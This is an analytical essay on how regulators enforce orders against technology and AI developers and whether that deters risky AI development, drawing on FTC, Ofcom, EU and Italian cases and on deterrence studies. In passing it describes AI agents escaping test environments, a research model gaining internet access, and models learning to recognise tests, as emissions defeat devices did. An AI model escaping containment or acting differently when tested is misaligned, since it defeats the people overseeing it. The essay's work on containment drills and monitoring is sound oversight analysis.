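Even an order with outside checks can fail. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The 20-year order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy settings and required a privacy programme, which an outside professional had to assess every two years. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PwC to carry out the assessments.

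In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica held data from a third-party app. About 270,000 people had installed the app, but it had collected information on up to 87 million, mostly their friends. Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, found in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that such assessments often relied on statements by the company's own managers.

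In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, in part by letting apps take data from users' friends despite those friends' privacy settings. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the business incentives behind the violations. The new order let the FTC reject Facebook's choice of assessor, barred the assessor from relying mainly on managers' statements, and required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then renamed Meta, had broken this order too. Meta called the allegation a political stunt.

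The 2012 order did little to stop the sharing while it was happening, but without it the FTC would have had no basis for a $5 billion civil penalty. The order was therefore useful as a threat, and it would have been more useful if the assessor had looked at the data.

### Rytr's withdrawn order

A regulator can also cancel an order that a company has obeyed. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's writing assistant produced customer reviews containing specific details that users had never supplied, and that people could post thousands of these reviews to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled that December and accepted a ban on selling any service that generates reviews. The commissioners had split three to two along party lines, and the FTC later cancelled the order.

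On 22 December 2025 the FTC's only two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, set the order aside. According to Mondaq, they said the complaint had not alleged that anyone posted a fake review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of one, and had not shown substantial harm to consumers. They also argued that if possible misuse were enough, makers of pencils and printers would be liable too, and that the order conflicted with the president's AI Action Plan. The FTC had cancelled an order without a request from the company only once or twice in the previous two decades, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

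The argument about missing evidence of harm is serious. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, can make up details about a product the user has never used. A more general criticism is that Rytr had agreed to the ban and had not asked for relief, and that the main change in the intervening year was the commission's majority. New majorities are entitled to change policy, but a company that expects such a change has less reason to spend money on complying.

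A regulator that wants its order to outlast an election should ask a court to issue it, because a judge then has to approve any change. California's lawsuit would produce such an order. The 2025 memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone, but a friendlier attorney general could agree to end it.

### Monitors, costs and revisions

Judges have supervised complicated software before. When Microsoft settled an antitrust case with the US government in 2002, the court's order set up a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft paid for the committee. Parts of the order were due to last five years but ran until 2011, largely because Microsoft was slow to produce technical documents it owed to other companies.

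A similar committee of ten engineers, each paid $500,000 a year, would cost a frontier developer $5 million a year, about an hour of OpenAI's revenue. The developer should pay the members but not choose them, for the reason the Gujarat pollution audits showed. The verification organisations that California will recognise under SB 813 could supply candidates. Staff should also be able to talk to the monitor without telling their managers. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

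FTC orders usually last 20 years, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so an order that prescribed a particular containment technique would soon be out of date. If an order instead told a developer to follow its own safety framework, the developer could rewrite the framework. Not For Private Gain points out that in May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower framework to satisfy SB 53 and the European code of practice. The new framework mostly covers models released to outsiders, while the company's older Preparedness Framework also covers models it uses internally.

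A better order would specify the result and let the developer change the method. It could require, for example, that OpenAI's staff notice 95 percent of staged escapes within ten minutes. The monitor would design harder escapes each year as models improved, and the judge would settle disputes about them. Under *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), federal courts can revise a consent decree when the facts have changed significantly, but an annual review written into the order would be quicker than litigating whether the facts had changed enough. The order could expire after several years without a breach, which would give the developer an incentive to comply.

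Anyone judging a proposed order could ask:

- Could a stranger read each term and tell whether a particular act would break it?
- Does the order cover models that the developer never releases?
- Can somebody the developer did not choose read the logs and run unannounced tests?
- Would a breach cost the developer more than it could gain?
- Would a judge have to approve before a new administration dropped the order?
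- Who updates the tests when the models change, and how often?

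## Judging whether enforcement deters risky development

A regulator that has collected a penalty or won an order still has to find out whether developers became more careful. Economists distinguish specific deterrence, the effect on the sanctioned company, from general deterrence, the effect on other companies that know about the sanction. General deterrence matters more with frontier AI, because a case against one developer leaves the others free to take the same risks.

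### Why a fall in violations proves little

Suppose a developer's agents escape from its test environments ten times in a year. A regulator fines the developer, which reports four escapes the next year. The fine may have caused the drop, but there are other possible explanations. Regulators tend to fine companies after unusually bad years, and the following year is usually better anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The escapes may also have frightened the developer into fixing the problem before the fine arrived, or it may have reported fewer escapes because it stopped looking for them.

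Comparing companies at a single moment makes enforcement look less effective than it is. Inspectors go where they expect trouble, so the companies they visit most look worse than the rest, as if inspections caused violations. Comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate for this reason, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). After correcting for this problem, Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that enforcement was associated with greater compliance at American paper mills.

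A common remedy is to compare the change at the fined company with the change elsewhere. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the fined company's results before and after the fine, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the other companies' average results, the estimated effect is

$$(A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0).$$

Suppose that before a fine, staff at every developer take 60 minutes to notice a staged escape. Afterward, the fined developer's staff take 20 minutes and the others' take 30. The formula subtracts the others' 30-minute improvement from the fined developer's 40-minute improvement and attributes the remaining 10 minutes to the fine. But if the other developers improved because they feared being next, the fine saved 40 minutes at one company and 30 at each of the others. The method requires comparison companies that the fine did not affect, but every frontier developer follows what happens to OpenAI.

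Serious incidents are also too rare for their number to show much about whether a penalty worked. If each of five developers has a 2 percent chance of a serious escape in any month, the chance of a year with no serious escape anywhere is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30 percent. A penalty that cut the monthly chance by two-thirds would raise this to about 67 percent. A quiet year is therefore only about twice as likely if the penalty worked as if it did nothing. A regulator would learn more from something it can measure every month, such as how quickly staff catch staged escapes.

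### Fines at paper mills

The most encouraging evidence on fines comes from water pollution regulation. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges every month. They committed 423 violations, for which regulators imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

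In the year after a mill was fined, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. The effect on the rest of the state shrank to about 27 percent in the second year. Formal warnings and orders without fines had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this result. Bad periods at a mill lasted no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation, so most mills would have recovered before the fine. Shimshack and Ward also tested whether mills lied about their pollution by checking whether they reported more when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they did. They could not rule out every other cause. For example, a new governor might have made a state tougher on polluters in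 several ways at once, and the study would then attribute the effects of all of them to the fine.

The fines were small, at about $2,700 each when spread over all 423 violations. The mills may also have feared bad publicity, worse relations with the regulator or larger fines later. This offers some hope that California's $1 million penalty could deter AI developers. But a mill gains little by exceeding a discharge limit for a month, whereas a few months' lead could be worth billions to an AI company. The mills also knew how to comply, mostly by maintaining their equipment and paying attention, while no developer yet knows how to contain every model it might build.

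Frontier developers would probably react to enforcement against one another as neighbouring mills did, since they watch each other at least as closely. But that reaction can't be measured in the same way, because Shimshack and Ward had 32,953 monthly readings, while an AI regulator has a few dozen incidents that developers chose to disclose or outsiders happened to find.

### Random inspections and bad publicity

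California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, which removes most of the bias that arises when inspectors pick bad workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the selected workplaces with 409 similar ones. According to a US Department of Labor review of the study, inspections reduced injuries by 9.5 percent and their cost by 26 percent. Sales, employment and firms' survival did not measurably change.

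The department rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list the agency had drawn its sample from, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which visits to make.

An inspector who sees an unguarded saw can tell the owner to guard it, so part of the improvement may have come from advice rather than fear. An inspector at an AI laboratory has fewer proven remedies to suggest. A regulator cannot learn much by randomly selecting one developer out of five, but random selection would still help within a single developer. The regulator could audit ten of the developer's forty test environments, chosen at random, and six months later run the same staged escapes in all forty. Engineers would probably copy fixes between environments, so comparing audited with unaudited ones would understate the benefit.

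Publicity may deter more than inspections do. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff, usually $40,000. Workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, except that OSHA publicizes their penalties. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity on other workplaces, and estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

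Johnson's 2017 draft estimated that one press release had the same effect as 40 or more inspections, though this estimate depends heavily on the method. After a press release about one workplace, others in the same sector within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations. By comparison, an earlier study found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28 to 48 percent. Johnson found the effect of press releases only where unions were strong, which suggests that employers feared their own workers' reaction.

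AI engineers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so a developer also has some reason to fear losing them if a regulator exposes it, though nobody has tested whether they leave. A press release about the Hugging Face intrusion would add less to what the public knows than OSHA's releases about local factories did, because the intrusion was world news before any regulator acted. But OSHA's releases also described the specific violations. A regulator that explained exactly which safeguard had failed would give rival developers something to check in their own systems.

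### The research as a whole

Those three studies alone give too optimistic a picture. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of how law affects corporate offending. Most of the average effects they could calculate pointed towards deterrence, but few were statistically significant. The same was true of punishment, for which they had the most data. Some measures seemed to make offending worse. Studies with weaker designs tended to find larger effects, which is a reason to distrust those effects.

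*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up using 58 studies, found that only one single type of measure had a significant deterrent effect on companies. This was regulatory policy, which includes inspections and an agency's resources, and even that result was inconsistent.

Fines may still deter some violations even if their average effect is insignificant. The reviews combine many offences and countries, as well as surveys asking managers what they would do, and a fine that deters pollution may not deter bribery. But a regulator should not assume that any penalty will cut violations by two-thirds, partly because the response may depend on company size. Gray and Shadbegian found that mills owned by larger firms reacted less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If frontier developers behave the same way, a regulator that relies on inspections alone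 will achieve less than it expects.

### Learning to pass the test

All of this research depends on an accurate measure of compliance, which diesel regulators lacked. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines agreed to a settlement of about $1 billion over engines that ran clean in the official test and much dirtier on the motorway. Anyone judging deterrence by official test results would have called the settlement a success. Volkswagen later put test-detecting software into about 11 million cars. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by driving cars on the road with portable measuring equipment, and found that one car emitted up to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

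The penalties did not permanently stop the practice, even among companies that had paid them. Cummins, one of the seven companies penalized in 1998, agreed in December 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices in pickup trucks, though it admitted no wrongdoing.

AI regulators depend on tests at least as much as emissions regulators do, and cheating on those tests is a harder problem for them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without any engineer intending it. A regulator that wants to know whether a fine improved containment should therefore run some drills that neither the staff nor the model can distinguish from ordinary work.

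A milder version has already appeared in online safety. In May 2026 X promised Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average. Its first quarterly figures met the target, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X was removing illegal content. Nobody has accused X of cheating. The target measured how quickly staff reviewed posts, but the public cares more about whether they removed the right ones.

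### What AI developers changed under pressure

There are only a few episodes of enforcement against AI developers, and they have no comparison groups. The best available way to judge deterrence is to describe what came before each change in a developer's behavior and what else could explain it.

| When | Pressure | Response | Other explanations | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2023 | Italy orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | ChatGPT goes offline in Italy, then returns with clearer privacy notices and an age check | Few, since the regulator had set the terms | Product |
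| October 2024–November 2025 | Families sue Character.AI; regulators ask questions | Company adds safety features, then ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Bad publicity; a change of business strategy | Product |
| August–September 2025 | Parents of a dead teenager sue OpenAI; FTC and attorneys general ask questions | OpenAI launches parental controls | Work may already have been under way; bad publicity | Product |
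| January 2026 | Several countries investigate or block Grok | X limits Grok's editing of images of real people | Public outrage; worried advertisers | Product |
| By October 2026 | Ofcom investigates X | X tightens age checks; Grok stops producing pornography for UK users | Few, for changes limited to the UK | Product |
| August 2026 | Florida's lawsuit; letter from fifteen attorneys general | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face intrusion itself | Development |
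| 20 September–1 October 2026 | California's investigation; Florida's motion during the pause | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had just gained internet access | Development |

Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors in late October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued the company. Other families had also sued, and in September 2025 the FTC had ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they protected children. Duffy reported that Character.AI acknowledged the "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology, a phrase that could refer to questions from regulators, journalists or grieving parents. No court or regulator had penalised the company. If legal pressure caused the change, it was through the threat of liability, which came mostly from private lawsuits.

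The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The company wrote about its plans for parental controls the same day and launched them on 29 September. A company is unlikely to design such a feature in a day, so the lawsuit probably sped up something OpenAI was already considering. The controls did not satisfy regulators, since at least eleven states later sued OpenAI, most of them at least partly over young users.

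### The Grok investigations

The case of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, provides better evidence because regulators acted within days. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users started asking the chatbot to undress women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 23,000 images that appeared to show children.

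Ofcom contacted X on 5 January (Ofcom, 2026). X first restricted the feature on 8 January, limiting it to paying subscribers. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, according to Ofcom's announcement, X had told the regulator that the Grok account could no longer make intimate images of people. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported that X added the later restrictions under pressure from European regulators, but that a Commission official found them insufficient. The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

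X made its main changes within about two weeks, before any regulator had fined it over Grok. Outrage among users and advertisers could explain much of that, as could the blocks that Indonesia and Malaysia imposed. But a change that applies only where a regulator has power is probably at least partly a response to that regulator, because public outrage isn't confined to those places. In January X said it would block some images only in countries where they were illegal. By October SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had stopped users in the UK from viewing, generating or sharing pornography with its separate Grok app, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

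The restrictions did not fully work. CNA noted that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented. Ofcom's investigation also found that users who had not proved they were adults could still view some pornography on X, which X's January announcements had not revealed. X then changed its checks.

Neither case has reached a decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the British case as open on 14 October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom has gathered most of its evidence. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must send X a provisional view and let X respond before deciding. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

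The Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special assessment before adding Grok's functions, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Commission can impose interim measures while it investigates, The Paypers noted.

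The Commission had fined X €120 million under the same Act on 5 December 2025, less than four weeks before the images began to spread. That fine concerned misleading blue ticks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it is not a fair test of whether fines improve risk assessment. But it does suggest that a fine for one breach may not make a company check for others. X's repairs were also slow. The Commission approved its plan for correcting breaches of the Act only in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), and the plan is not known to cover Grok.

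### Italy's annulled fine

OpenAI no longer has to pay its best-known European penalty. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined it €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not telling people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The decision had been the only final one in Europe applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

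The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, because it ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead on its cross-border activities. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante made its decision. The court held that unfinished cases move to the new lead authority, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*.

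OpenAI set up its Dublin subsidiary four days after the data breach that prompted Italy's investigation. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and American technology companies often choose Ireland for other reasons. Still, a rival following the case would have learned that opening an office in Ireland can end an Italian investigation.

The fine probably deterred very little. The Garante's March 2023 order had a much clearer effect because it kept ChatGPT off the Italian market until OpenAI met the regulator's terms. OpenAI did so in about a month, whereas the fine took 20 months to impose and was gone 16 months later.

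The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models throughout the EU, so moving to Dublin would not help a developer escape them. Appeals are a more general problem. The privacy campaign group noyb, cited by PPC Land, calculated that Ireland's regulator had collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it had imposed on major companies. Billions of euros were still under appeal. A developer estimating its expected penalty will therefore consider both the chance of being caught and the chance that a court cancels the fine.

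### Did enforcement change development?

Most of the responses in the table changed who could use a product or what it would produce. None of those responses shows that a developer stopped building a dangerous capability, because a company can block sexual images for British users without changing how it trains its next model.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It then cut frontier training off from the live internet, built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, and introduced a review before staff may start using a research model. These changes affect unreleased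 models, the kind of model with which the Hugging Face intrusion began.

California did not sue until 16 November, so its lawsuit did not cause either pause, though the prospect of a lawsuit may have contributed. Florida had sued in June, and fifteen attorneys general had sent OpenAI a letter on 3 August telling it to stop the kind of test that led to the intrusion. The August pause came 15 days after that letter. California opened its formal investigation in September.

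The incidents are a simpler explanation for the pauses than fear of regulators. The August pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion by about a month, and OpenAI began the September pause after a research model gained limited internet access. In a reply to California's lawsuit, quoted by CBS News, OpenAI's spokesman also said the company's work on misbehaving models began after the Hugging Face incident. A company facing lawsuits would rather say that it acted on its own initiative, but the timing supports his account. Fear of regulators may still have made the pauses longer or the new controls stricter, but only OpenAI's internal messages could show that.

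General deterrence would be easier to detect at other developers. If Google or Meta had no incident of its own but tightened its containment after OpenAI received a subpoena, enforcement would be a good explanation. No such case is public. Anthropic searched its records in July, but it did so because OpenAI had published its account, before any attorney general had written to OpenAI about the intrusion.

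Regulators have had more visible success with products partly because they can observe them. Ofcom could tell within days that Grok had changed, and reporters could check by typing requests. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the 35-second halt in the same way.

### Unwanted responses

Enforcement can also push developers to behave worse, or to give up work that people would have valued. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

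Developers may disclose less about their incidents. They have a clear incentive to do so, because OpenAI's disclosures supplied material for several lawsuits, but there is no data yet showing a decline. To measure one, outsiders would need to know how many incidents developers had and how many they kept quiet. A rise in the share of incidents that first become public through victims, journalists or employees would suggest that developers are disclosing less. The evidence from paper mills is mildly reassuring, because Shimshack and Ward found no increase in misreporting after fines. But a mill employee who falsified a monthly report could go to prison, and AI developers do not have to file a comparable monthly report on every escape.

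One case suggests that fear of enforcement may lead developers to make vaguer commitments. OpenAI published its narrower safety framework in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the older one. The need to comply with SB 53 and the European code, rather than fear of enforcement, could explain the change. X, by contrast, gave Ofcom precise figures. Besides the 24-hour average, it agreed to assess at least 85 percent of reports within 48 hours and to submit data every quarter for a year. Ofcom negotiated those figures directly, whereas California lets each developer write its own framework.

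Nobody has shown that enforcement makes developers keep models internal for longer. The European rules give them a reason to, because most duties start when a model reaches the market. To test this, a researcher would need to know when staff first used each model and when it was released, for several years before and after the Commission gained its powers. Developers do not routinely publish when staff first used a model. OpenAI's prototype is not evidence of such a shift, because the company says it never intended to release the model and built it before the Commission could fine anyone.

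The evidence is strongest for withdrawal from markets. ChatGPT, for example, was offline in Italy for a month. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot by about a month after Ireland's regulator asked for more information about privacy. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Character.AI's decision about minors was also a withdrawal, though many parents would say it was the result they wanted.

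Other industries show the same pattern over longer periods. Shimshack and Ward cite studies in which steel mills that expected more enforcement were more likely to close, and companies moved paper production towards states with weaker rules. An AI developer can avoid strict rules more easily than a mill can, since it can keep its laboratory in San Francisco and not sell in Europe. Staying out of the European market protects users there from the product, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an agent escaping during testing.

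There is some evidence that stricter controls slow work. OpenAI said its own had slowed its research, and its two pauses together lasted about three and a half weeks. Whether that was a loss depends on which work stopped. A safety regulator would want the company to delay training a model it could not yet contain, but a delay to medical research would be a real loss. The random inspections in California did not measurably hurt firms' sales or employment, which is reassuring about costs in general, but a safety inspection does not normally halt a firm's main work for weeks. PPC Land reports that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, has estimated that the GDPR raised European firms' data costs by about 20 percent compared with American ones. That figure measures the cost of the rules themselves, and no comparable estimate isolates the cost of enforcing them against an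 AI developer.
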